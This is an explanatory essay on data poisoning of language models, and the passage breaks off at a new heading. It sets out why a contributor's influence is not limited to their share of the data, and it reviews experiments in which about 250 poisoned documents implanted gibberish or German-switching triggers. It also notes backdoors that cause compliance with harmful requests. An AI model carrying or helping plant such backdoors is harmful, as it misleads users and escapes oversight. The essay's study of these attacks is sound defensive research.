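# How few poisoned examples can change a language model, and why a contributor's influence is not limited by their share of the data

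## How many people's data trains one model, and what poisoning is

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. It learns to do this from data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers run a large amount of text through the model and, after each batch, adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to make its predictions slightly better. Other people produced nearly all of this data by writing web pages, composing sample answers and judging which of two replies was better.

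Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces its first use on deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to training pictures of stop signs so that an image classifier would misread them. People who build or study language models often reason that someone who supplies a tiny fraction of the data can change the model only a tiny amount. To judge whether they are right, we need to know who supplies which data, and at what point in training.

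### Who contributes at each stage

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token by training on up to trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a personal website with text. The programs that gather training text may pick up any of it. Wikipedia alone made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. Developers rely on automatic filters because there are too many documents for people to read.

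After pretraining, a model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. For a narrow task such as spam detection, a few thousand examples usually suffice, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Volunteers have written some public collections of demonstrations, and developers also buy them from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could infiltrate these contractors. A contractor who writes 100 of 5,000 demonstrations contributes 2% of the data, a far larger share than any blogger could have in pretraining.

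Next come judgements. A rater reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and many such labelled pairs make up the preference data. Developers can use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

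Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the raters' labels as closely as possible. Then, in reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the main model is trained to write answers that score well. A rater's label therefore affects users indirectly, through the reward model, which also scores answers to requests no rater has seen. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

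Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, for instance by testing whether a command does what was requested. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows the order used for OLMo 3: pretraining, demonstrations, preference pairs by the direct method, then checkable tasks. In that last stage nobody rates the model's answers, so people influence the model only by choosing the tasks and writing the tests.

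The word contributor covers anyone whose documents, demonstrations or ratings enter the training data at any of these stages.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training item that someone has placed or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are implanted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In a harmless example from the experiments of Souly and colleagues, some training documents associate a trigger with a switch from English to German. The trained model continues English prompts in English, but switches to German when a prompt contains the trigger.

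Two percentages describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the fraction of test inputs with the trigger on which the implanted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the fraction of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Here the implanted behaviour is replying in German, and the normal behaviour is replying in English. If 180 of 200 prompts with the trigger get German replies, and 199 of 200 without it get English replies, the attack success rate is 90% and clean accuracy is 99.5%.

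A poisoner wants both numbers high. When clean accuracy is high, ordinary evaluation doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the cue never appears in it. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, on prompts that contain something similar to the cue but not the cue itself. A model that stays in English on these prompts has learned to respond to the exact cue rather than to every odd string.

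Poisoning does not need a trigger. In one of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the poisoned documents favoured one product over a rival, such as one printer brand over another, and the finished chatbots tended to favour the same product for any user who asked about that comparison. Attackers can also poison ratings, though results so far are mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models learned the preference in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but their own answers only partly reflected it.

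### Poison count and poison share

There are two ways to measure the amount of poison in a dataset. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The poison share is that number divided by the size of the training set, or the same fraction in tokens. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, define efficiency by the share, as how much success an attacker gets for a given percentage of the data. For a dataset of fixed size, the choice hardly matters because either number can be calculated from the other. It matters when the dataset grows, as it does when models get larger.

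The best-known rule for that growth comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. They found that the two should grow in proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should get twice the tokens. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

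A short calculation, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats, explains why the ratio stays constant. Take a model's prediction error to be

E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Computing cost is roughly proportional to N × D. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrinks the third, so a fixed budget forces a trade between them. The experiments put α and β nearly equal, and in that case the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α). The budget has dropped out of the formula, so the same ratio holds for small and large models. An α of 0.35 and a B of 2.85 times A give 20.

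This is only a rule of thumb, and on other data, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the optimum at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more data than either figure implies. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in every prediction. At that median, a model with 5 billion parameters sees 5.2 trillion tokens, compared with 100 billion under the 20-to-1 rule.

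The table below covers five datasets. The first two follow the 20-to-1 rule exactly, and the token totals for OLMo 3 and Meta's Llama 3 come from *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). The third column is calculated with a fixed share of 0.1%, and the last with a fixed amount of one million poisoned tokens.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Poison needed for a 0.1% share | What one million poisoned tokens amount to |
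|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 12 million tokens | 1 token in 12,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 260 million tokens | 1 in 260,000 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 billion tokens | 1 in 1.4 million |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 6 trillion | 6 billion tokens | 1 in 6 million |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 15 billion tokens | 1 in 15 million |

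The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, making up 0.1% of the smallest dataset would take about 7,000 documents, which one determined person might manage. Making up the same share of Llama 3's training data would take about nine million.

### The percentage assumption before October 2025

Until October 2025, research on pretraining poisoning assumed an attacker who controls some percentage of the data. The main example is a study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and replaced 0.1% of the pretraining text with poison. They then fine-tuned every model on clean demonstrations and clean preference pairs, as a developer would, and tested which of the four implanted behaviours survived. Gibberish on cue, repetition of a private prompt on cue, and slanted comparisons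 survived, but compliance with harmful requests on cue did not measurably survive. The gibberish attack still worked when they lowered the poisoned share to 0.001%.

They also argued that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the data. An earlier estimate held that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which makes up 4.3% of OLMo's data, so about 0.27% of the whole would be within reach. But 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the data, Souly and colleagues observe, the practical risk falls as models grow. Anthropic, the AI company that ran that later study with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, also describes the existing assumption as being that larger models would need proportionally more poison.

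The conclusion that large models are safer rests on the difficulty of supplying so much poison, not on any finding that they resist it better. Zhang and colleagues called the effect of model size an open question, and saw that larger models were more vulnerable to their attack that extracts private prompts. Fendley and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which larger models seemed more susceptible during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues, who held the poisoned share at 0.1%, also found larger models more affected.

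The 2024 design could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share of the data. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and cutting the share by a factor of ten also cut the number by a factor of ten. Separating the two requires increasing the clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed. Souly and colleagues did this and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

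### One model, many principals

A principal is a person whose preferences a shared AI should serve. A chatbot with a million users has a million principals, and many of them are also contributors, through what they publish or how they rate answers. A contributor need not be a principal, since a blogger may shape a model she never uses. A principal who is also a contributor has a reason to misreport her opinions. If she wants the model to favour a certain view, she can rate answers more harshly, or write more one-sidedly, than her real opinion warrants.

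If a contributor's influence is not limited by their share of the training data, one person may be able to change what the model tells everyone else, at least on some questions. Having many contributors would protect the model if influence were proportional to share, because one dishonest person in a million could shift its answers by only about a millionth. The developer would then have little need to check who was reporting truthfully.

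In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it update in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts Tay among the few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. In another case from about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. They relied on volume, as we would expect if influence were proportional to share of the data. The 250 documents are much harder to explain that way, and they raise the question of whether a small share of the training data guarantees a small influence on the model for any contributor, honest or not.

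## The proportional influence bound: true on average, false for a single input

If a learner fits its training data exactly, a small share of that data can change its behavior only slightly on average across ordinary inputs. But a small share does not limit the change on any single input. Both results follow from a few lines of algebra.

The proportional influence bound is the claim that a contributor with a given share of the data can change the model by at most about that share. The mathematics behind it comes from statistics. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate a quantity when an unknown process has corrupted some of the measurements. In his model, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes along with its variants, a fraction 1 − e of the data comes from the distribution the statistician cares about, and a fraction e comes from some other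 distribution that could be anything. If p stands for everyone else's data and q for one contributor's, the training data follow the mixture

m = (1 − e)p + eq

Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance between m and p is e times the distance between p and q, a step that *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so m is within e of p. If 0.1% of the documents are poison, the proportion with any given property, such as praising a certain printer, differs from the clean proportion by at most 0.1 percentage points. The same limit applies to an attacker who inspects the dataset before choosing which 0.1% to replace.

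This is a fact about the dataset as a whole. A user gets an answer to one input, so we also need to know how the contributor's influence varies from input to input.

### What an exact learner does with one input

Suppose a learner fits its data exactly. For each input x, it gives every answer as often as that answer follows x in the training data. Let p(x) be the frequency of x in everyone else's data and q(x) its frequency in the contributor's. Among all training items with input x, the contributor's make up the fraction

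w(x) = e·q(x) / ((1 − e)·p(x) + e·q(x))

The learner's output on an input x mixes the contributor's answer, with weight w(x), and everyone else's answer, with weight 1 − w(x). So w(x) is the contributor's pointwise influence, meaning their effect on the output for that input.

To get the average influence, multiply w(x) by p(x), the frequency of x among ordinary inputs, and add up over all x. Dropping e·q(x) from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

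p(x)·w(x) ≤ p(x)·e·q(x) / ((1 − e)·p(x)) = e·q(x) / (1 − e)

The q(x) add up to at most 1, so the average is at most e/(1 − e). For a contributor with 0.1% of the data, this is 0.1001%. The proof works for any q, so no choice of documents can raise the contributor's average influence over an exact learner above this bound.

A slightly longer calculation shows where the influence goes. Averaged over the whole training mixture, w is exactly e. Averaged over ordinary inputs only, it is

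(e − A) / (1 − e)

where A is the average of w² over the training mixture. A is never less than e², so the average over ordinary inputs never exceeds e. It equals e when the contributor writes about the same things as everyone else, in the same proportions. It falls as the contributor concentrates on fewer inputs. If the contributor's inputs never appear in anyone else's data, A equals e and the average influence on ordinary inputs is zero.

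However, the contributor then has total influence on their own inputs. Where p(x) = 0, the first term in the denominator of w(x) vanishes, so w(x) = 1 however small e is. A backdoor works this way because ordinary text does not contain its trigger. Ordinary evaluation misses the backdoor because it measures only the average, which concentration pushes toward zero.

The average bound still limits how many ordinary inputs a contributor can dominate. If w averages at most e, it can reach one half on at most 2e of the inputs. For a share of 0.1%, that is at most one ordinary question in 500. An assistant that answers a million ordinary questions a day could therefore give up to 2,000 answers a day in which that contributor has at least half the weight.

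Real learners only approximate their data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved a version of the result that allows for this. In their setup a classifier sorts inputs into two classes, and an attacker shifts a fraction e of the training inputs by a fixed amount and gives them all the same label. They bound the model's error separately on clean and on triggered inputs:

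error on clean inputs ≤ (error on the training mixture) / (1 − e) + overlap term

error on triggered inputs ≤ (error on the training mixture) / e + overlap term

The overlap term depends on how much clean data lies far out in the direction of the shift. If the clean data have no spread in that direction, the term is zero and even the slightest shift that way succeeds. A shift succeeds here if the model's error on both kinds of input shrinks, as data accumulate, at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

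They also tested the generative version on a model that draws handwritten digits when given a label from 0 to 9. They added an eleventh label that no clean example used, so p(x) = 0 for that label, and paired it with pictures of a 7 with a small square in the corner. The trained model drew the marked 7 for the new label and ordinary digits for the old ones, with an error below 0.01 in both cases.

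### Local share

The formula for w(x) becomes simpler in counts. If the dataset has N items, then e·N·q(x) is the number of the contributor's items with input x, and (1 − e)·N·p(x) is the number of everyone else's. Call them k and c. N cancels and leaves

w = k / (k + c)

Two inputs are rarely identical in practice, so counting the items about a topic is more useful. The contributor's local share is then k/(k + c). The table shows this share for a contributor of 250 documents, assuming that all of them are about the same topic. In a dataset of 100 million documents, the contributor's overall share is 0.00025% in every row.

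| Other people's documents on the topic | Local share of 250 documents |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

Adding 250 documents to a topic that already has a million makes almost no difference. If the topic has only 50, the added documents outnumber the rest five to one, and an exact learner would repeat the contributor's view in five answers out of six.

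Now suppose the dataset grows tenfold with the same mix of topics. The contributor's local share of the largest topic drops to 0.0025%, much as the proportional view would predict. On the topic with 50 documents, it drops from 83% to 33%, which is still a large influence for a contributor whose overall share is now one in four million. On the topic that nobody else writes about, it stays at 100%, because there are still no other documents on that topic.

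Local share is only as exact as the boundary of the topic. For example, articles about laser printers in general may or may not affect a neural network's answer to a question about one particular laser printer. That depends on how the network generalises, which nobody can determine from the documents alone. Estimating the effect for a trained network takes other tools, such as influence functions, which approximate how an output would change if one training example had been given more or less weight in training.

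### The same result in least squares

Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line or plane to data, shows the same gap between average and pointwise influence, and it does not need the assumption of an exact learner. Take n examples with d features each, and let X be the table that holds them, one row per example. The leverage of example i is

h_i = x_iᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i

where x_i is the example's own row. It is the amount by which the fitted value at example i moves when the label of example i moves by one unit. Leverage always lies between 0 and 1. As long as no feature is redundant, the leverages of all n examples add up to d, so the average is d/n. With a thousand features and a million examples, that is 0.1%.

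One example can still have a leverage of 1. Suppose that only example i has a nonzero value for some feature. The method can then adjust that feature's coefficient to fit example i exactly without changing any other prediction, so the person who chose the label of example i determines the model's prediction for it.

The link to local share is exact if the features are topics and each example belongs to just one. The fitted value for a topic is then the mean of its labels, and each example's leverage is 1 divided by the number of examples in its topic. An example in a topic of 50,000 has a leverage of 0.002%, and an example alone in its topic has a leverage of 100%. If someone supplies k examples in a topic where others have supplied c, those k examples have a combined weight of k/(k + c) in the fitted value.

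Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, use a regression of this kind to calculate how much damage a given share of poison does. Each of their examples involves a single coordinate, which represents a topic. If there are about as many coordinates as examples, each coordinate gets only a handful of clean examples, and one poisoned example can make its estimate very wrong. The poison share then determines how many coordinates are affected, but not how badly, so the added error grows in proportion to the share. If there are far more examples than coordinates, every coordinate gets some poison and a lot of clean data. Each estimate is off by a small amount proportional to the share, so the squared error grows as the square of the share. Cutting the poison tenfold reduces the added error tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

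Their full model also clips extreme examples to limit each one's influence. Looser clipping preserves more of the signal in rare clean examples but gives each poisoned example more influence, so the best setting depends on how much poison there is. With the best setting, and for one particular frequency of extreme values, the error grows as the square root of the poisoned share when there are few examples per coordinate, and in proportion to the share when there are many. In simulations, the exponent moved between 1/2 and 1 as they changed the ratio of coordinates to examples.

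### Average damage in trained language models

Halder and colleagues also trained language models, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text with different shares of poison. The poisoned items were short chats in which a fixed trigger preceded either gibberish or a passage in French. They compared each model with a clean one of the same design that had trained on the same number of tokens, and measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts: a perplexity of 20 means that it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison share:

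Δ ≈ C·eᵃ

The experiment did not measure whether the triggers worked, so it concerns only average influence. It used larger poison shares than backdoor studies do because the goal was to see overall damage.

The exponent a is what makes the result interesting, because a simple argument predicts that it should be 2. Take a model with a single parameter θ. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − e)·L_clean(θ) + e·L_poison(θ)

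Let θ₀ be the value that minimises the clean loss, H the curvature of the clean loss at that point, and g the slope of the poison loss there. At the new minimum the total slope is zero. For small e this means H·(θ − θ₀) + e·g = 0, so the parameter moves by −e·g/H, in proportion to the share. But the error on clean text is also at its minimum at θ₀, and near a minimum a curve is almost flat. If its curvature is G, the error rises by

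½·G·(e·g/H)²

which is proportional to e². Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters. The proof requires that the losses be smooth, in the strict sense that a power series describes them, and that θ₀ be a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Under those conditions only whole-number powers of e can appear, and the first power drops out because the slope at the minimum is zero.

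A quadratic law would be better for developers than a proportional one. The average damage from a 0.1% share would be a hundredth of the damage from a 1% share, instead of a tenth.

The models did not follow it. An exponent of 1 means damage is proportional to share, while an exponent near 0 means the amount of poison hardly matters within the range tested. Early in training the exponent was close to 1. As training went on, it fell toward 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At an exponent of 0.3, removing nine-tenths of the poison would only halve the damage. Larger models also had a larger constant C at the end of training, so their higher exponents do not show that they were more robust.

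The exponent may be near 1 partly because both runs had the same token budget. The poisoned model therefore saw less clean text, which alone would raise its error roughly in proportion to the poisoned share. Halder and colleagues give another reason. A model at a given point in training is not exactly at the minimum of the error on held-out text, so the slope there is not zero, and a small shift in the parameters changes the error in proportion to the size of the shift.

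They attribute the fractional exponents to directions in which the loss barely curves. The shift in the formula above is e·g/H, so a little poison moves the parameters a long way where H is tiny. Training is slow in those directions, and the poison affects more of them as training continues. They found evidence of many such directions in a 168-million-parameter model. Their exact results concern the simplified regression, and they present the link to language-model training as a hypothesis.

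These measurements also give some reason to doubt the average bound. For an exact learner, a share e of poisoned documents cannot raise clean perplexity by more than a fraction e/(1 − e), because the mixture still gives every clean document at least 1 − e times its old probability. A power law with an exponent below 1 would exceed that limit if it held down to very small shares. Halder and colleagues warn that it may not hold that far, and whether any of their models exceeded the limit depends on C as well as a. But their poison followed a trigger, and an exact learner would have applied almost none of what it learned there to ordinary text. In a real network, triggered and ordinary text share parameters, so poison can worsen predictions even on inputs it does not mention. I would trust the average bound as a rough guide for trained models, but not as a guarantee.

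### The premise that fails

People who cite the proportional influence bound usually want more than the average version. They want to conclude that a contributor with a share e can change any given answer by at most about e. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A fraction e of the training data comes from the contributor and the rest from other people. This is true by definition.
2. The model reproduces the mixture it trained on. This is roughly true, with the departures that Halder and colleagues measured.
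3. The contributor's data cover the same inputs as everyone else's, in similar proportions. This one fails.

We can say how badly the third premise fails for a given input. Let r be the ratio q(x)/p(x), which tells us how many times more often the contributor writes about x than other people do. Then

w = e·r / (1 − e + e·r)

If r is 1 everywhere, w equals e everywhere, and the strong conclusion holds. If r is never more than 10, the contributor's influence on any answer is at most about ten times their share of the data. On the topic with a million other documents, the 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million have an r of 100, so the contributor's influence there is a hundred times their share, though still only 0.025%. On the topic with 50 other documents, r is two million.

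The value of r does not depend on motive. Someone who writes 250 honest articles about the history of one small village has the same local share as someone who writes 250 dishonest ones. Most people write about a few things far more than others do, so a high r on some topic is normal and not a sign of an attack. The strong bound needs only the third premise to hold, but ordinary specialisation is enough to make that premise false. Some training methods, notably differential privacy, do limit how much any one person's data can affect any output, but they do so by changing how the model learns, not by relying on the size of the share.

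### Why one poisoned document is not enough

The formula can also overestimate a poisoned document's influence. If no clean document contains the trigger, c is 0, and a single poisoned document has a local share of 1/(1 + 0), or 100%. An exact learner would need only that one document, but real language models need many more. Souly and colleagues used 250.

This is probably because a language model generalizes across inputs instead of keeping a separate record for each one. A prompt that contains a trigger is still mostly ordinary English, and the model has learned from millions of clean documents to continue ordinary English with more of the same. Those documents affect its response to the prompt even though none of them contains the trigger. The effective value of c is therefore not zero, but we can't calculate it from the algebra.

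The bounds from Wang and colleagues do not fill the gap. Their bound on triggered inputs divides the average error by the poison share e, which multiplies it by 400,000 for 250 documents in 100 million. If the average error shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset, the two effects cancel, and the bound depends only on the number of poisoned documents. If it shrinks more slowly, the bound gets weaker as the dataset grows and soon guarantees nothing. Their theorems on successful attacks assume that the poison share stays above some fixed level, and leave open what happens when it shrinks toward zero. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the answer depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm.

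Their example is a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training examples. Suppose it takes a majority vote among the 99 nearest. If the clean examples are all further from the triggered input than the poisoned ones, an attacker needs 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset has a million examples or a trillion. If the number of neighbours grows with the dataset, the attacker needs more. We can't tell from p, q and e which kind of learner a language model resembles, so researchers had to find out by training models on datasets of different sizes.

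## Pretraining experiments: the number of poisoned documents decides, not the share

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models on datasets of different sizes, each with the same number of poisoned documents. The poison still worked in their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, where it made up less than two millionths of the data. If its success depended on its share, it should have stopped working as the clean data grew.

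### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Following the Chinchilla rule, they gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, so these datasets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on datasets half and twice as large, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, which made 24 configurations. They trained each configuration three times to account for chance variation between runs, for 72 models in all.

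Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Anthropic says it chose this backdoor because researchers can measure it on a pretrained model straight away, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

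To score a model, the researchers took 300 passages it had not trained on and had it continue each one twice, once with the trigger appended and once without. They then compared the perplexity of the two continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so fluent prose scores low and random tokens score high. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

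The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the increase was above 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues state that this is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. If the larger model had needed the same share of poisoned data as the smaller one, the attack would have taken about 5,400 documents.

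The table gives these shares for all four models, along with approximate readings from the charts that Anthropic published.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began | Final perplexity increase with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
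| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–150 | 400–500 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model had the highest share of poison and the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents this difference disappeared, and all four models ended with increases between about 355 and 460. So 250 documents was probably close to the minimum needed for a backdoor in the smallest model.

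The fourth column is more informative than the final scores, because the experiment used only three doses. The final scores show only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. A threshold that rose from 110 documents to 240 as the models grew would have produced the same successes and failures. The training curves rule that out, because the larger models, if anything, started to write gibberish after fewer poisoned documents.

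The 13-billion-parameter model also allows a comparison in which only the amount of clean data changes. The backdoor appeared after roughly 60 billion tokens in the runs with 500 poisoned documents and after roughly 150 billion in the runs with 250. In both cases the model had trained on between 100 and 150 poisoned documents by then, although it had trained on more than twice as much clean text in the runs with 250.

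Most of the comparisons change two things at once, since the larger models also had larger datasets. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the number of poisoned documents required could stay constant because more clean data raises it while a bigger model lowers it. The runs with half and double the data test this by keeping the model the same. The 600-million-parameter model began to write gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether its dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. That suggests the amount of clean data has little effect of its own, at least over a fourfold range.

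The poisoned documents had the same average length throughout, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of documents from that of the number of tokens. The result can be described equally well as about 250 documents or about 420,000 tokens. Measured in tokens, the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues is also consistent with this result. The smallest amount of poisoned data that worked there was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, which is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of this length.

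The finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough applies to how the model behaves when the trigger appears. But in the models that Halder and colleagues trained, the loss of quality on ordinary text grew with the poisoned share of the training data.

### Changing the share in a half-trained model

Full pretraining runs take a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues used a method that needs less to study other variables. They started from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved at intervals during training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model about halfway through its training, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text.

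This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. This requires more of the model than producing gibberish, because it has to keep writing sensibly in another language. The experiment could not test the more worrying case, a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a pretrained model that has had no safety training will often continue a harmful text even without a trigger.

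They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every batch, every second batch or every fifth). They report overall poison shares of 0.1% to 5%, but the settings they list give 2% to 50%. They also give the length of the runs as 100 batches in one place and 300 in another, so I would not rely on the exact figures. In both ranges, the highest share was at least 25 times the lowest.

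The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. A run with a lower share of poisoned data trained on more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned examples, but its success rate at that point was about the same.

But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of updates on poisoned data matters as well as the number of examples, since training updates the model once per batch, however many poisoned examples the batch contains. They expect this to matter little in practice, because a real attacker's documents would rarely land in the same batch.

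They also tested whether the timing of the poisoning matters. They started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens), and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four of these batches.

For this comparison, the researchers fixed the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move after each batch, at the low value Pythia's developers used near the end of training. About the same number of batches was enough with the original learning rates, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

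Each Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences, so four batches amount to about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. This shows that 250 isn't a universal number, though not that German is 16 times harder to implant than gibberish, because batches full of poison are the least efficient way to deliver it. In both experiments, the number of poisoned examples required stayed constant for a given behaviour and a given way of mixing in the poison.

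The poisoned Pythia models still behaved normally without the trigger, and their clean accuracy did not change. At first they sometimes switched to German on cues that resembled the trigger, which lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, but that accuracy recovered during later clean training. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

### An equation that leaves out the dataset size

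Souly and colleagues also looked for a formula that predicts the attack success rate (ASR) from the amount of poison β and the dataset size n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple operations, such as multiplication and powers, for a formula that fits the data. For Pythia it produced

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The formula does not include the dataset size n. It gives a success rate of 0.5% with no poison, 14% at β = 1, 48% at β = 2, 76% at β = 3, 90% at β = 4 and 96% at β = 5.

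The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but its reported values make sense only if β counts poisoned batches. Otherwise five poisoned examples would be enough, which contradicts the paper's other results. If β counts batches, the 90% result at β = 4 agrees with the checkpoint experiment, where four batches produced a high success rate.

They warn against reading much into the formula's exact form. Many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, and small changes to the data or to the operations the program may use can produce a different one. They therefore call their results "scaling trends" rather than "laws". The corresponding formulas for fine-tuning do contain n, but its effect is weak.

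The absence of n from the formula is weak evidence about much larger datasets. If the formula comes from the checkpoint experiment, as the values suggest, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. A slow increase in the required dose, for instance in proportion to the logarithm of n, would be hard to detect over that range.

### What further training does to the backdoor

The backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained three poisoned Pythia models until the German switch worked nearly every time, then continued training them on at least 1,700 batches of clean text. The success rate fell slowly in all three models, but at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. With only three such cases, they drew no conclusion about which ways of mixing in the poison make a backdoor last.

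In a separate run, the model trained on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then finished the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches that followed. If that is right, clean batches 10 to 100 weaken the backdoor about as much as batches 100 to 1,000 do, so it fades quickly at first and then very slowly.

Slow fading also helps explain the main result. With 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens. Most of each document's effect must have lasted until the next one, or the backdoor could not have built up.

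Training the model to be an assistant almost completely removed the Pythia backdoor. German output stood in for harmful output in this experiment, so the simulated alignment data taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. After 250 updates on this data, the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 general instructions.

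This test favoured the developer because the alignment data directly targeted the implanted behaviour. Ordinary safety training also targets harmful compliance directly, including when a backdoor causes it, but a developer who does not know that a backdoor makes the model switch to German has no reason to train against it. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that harmful compliance was the only one of four behaviours that did not measurably survive post-training.

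Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training. They did not post-train any of the 72 gibberish models.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

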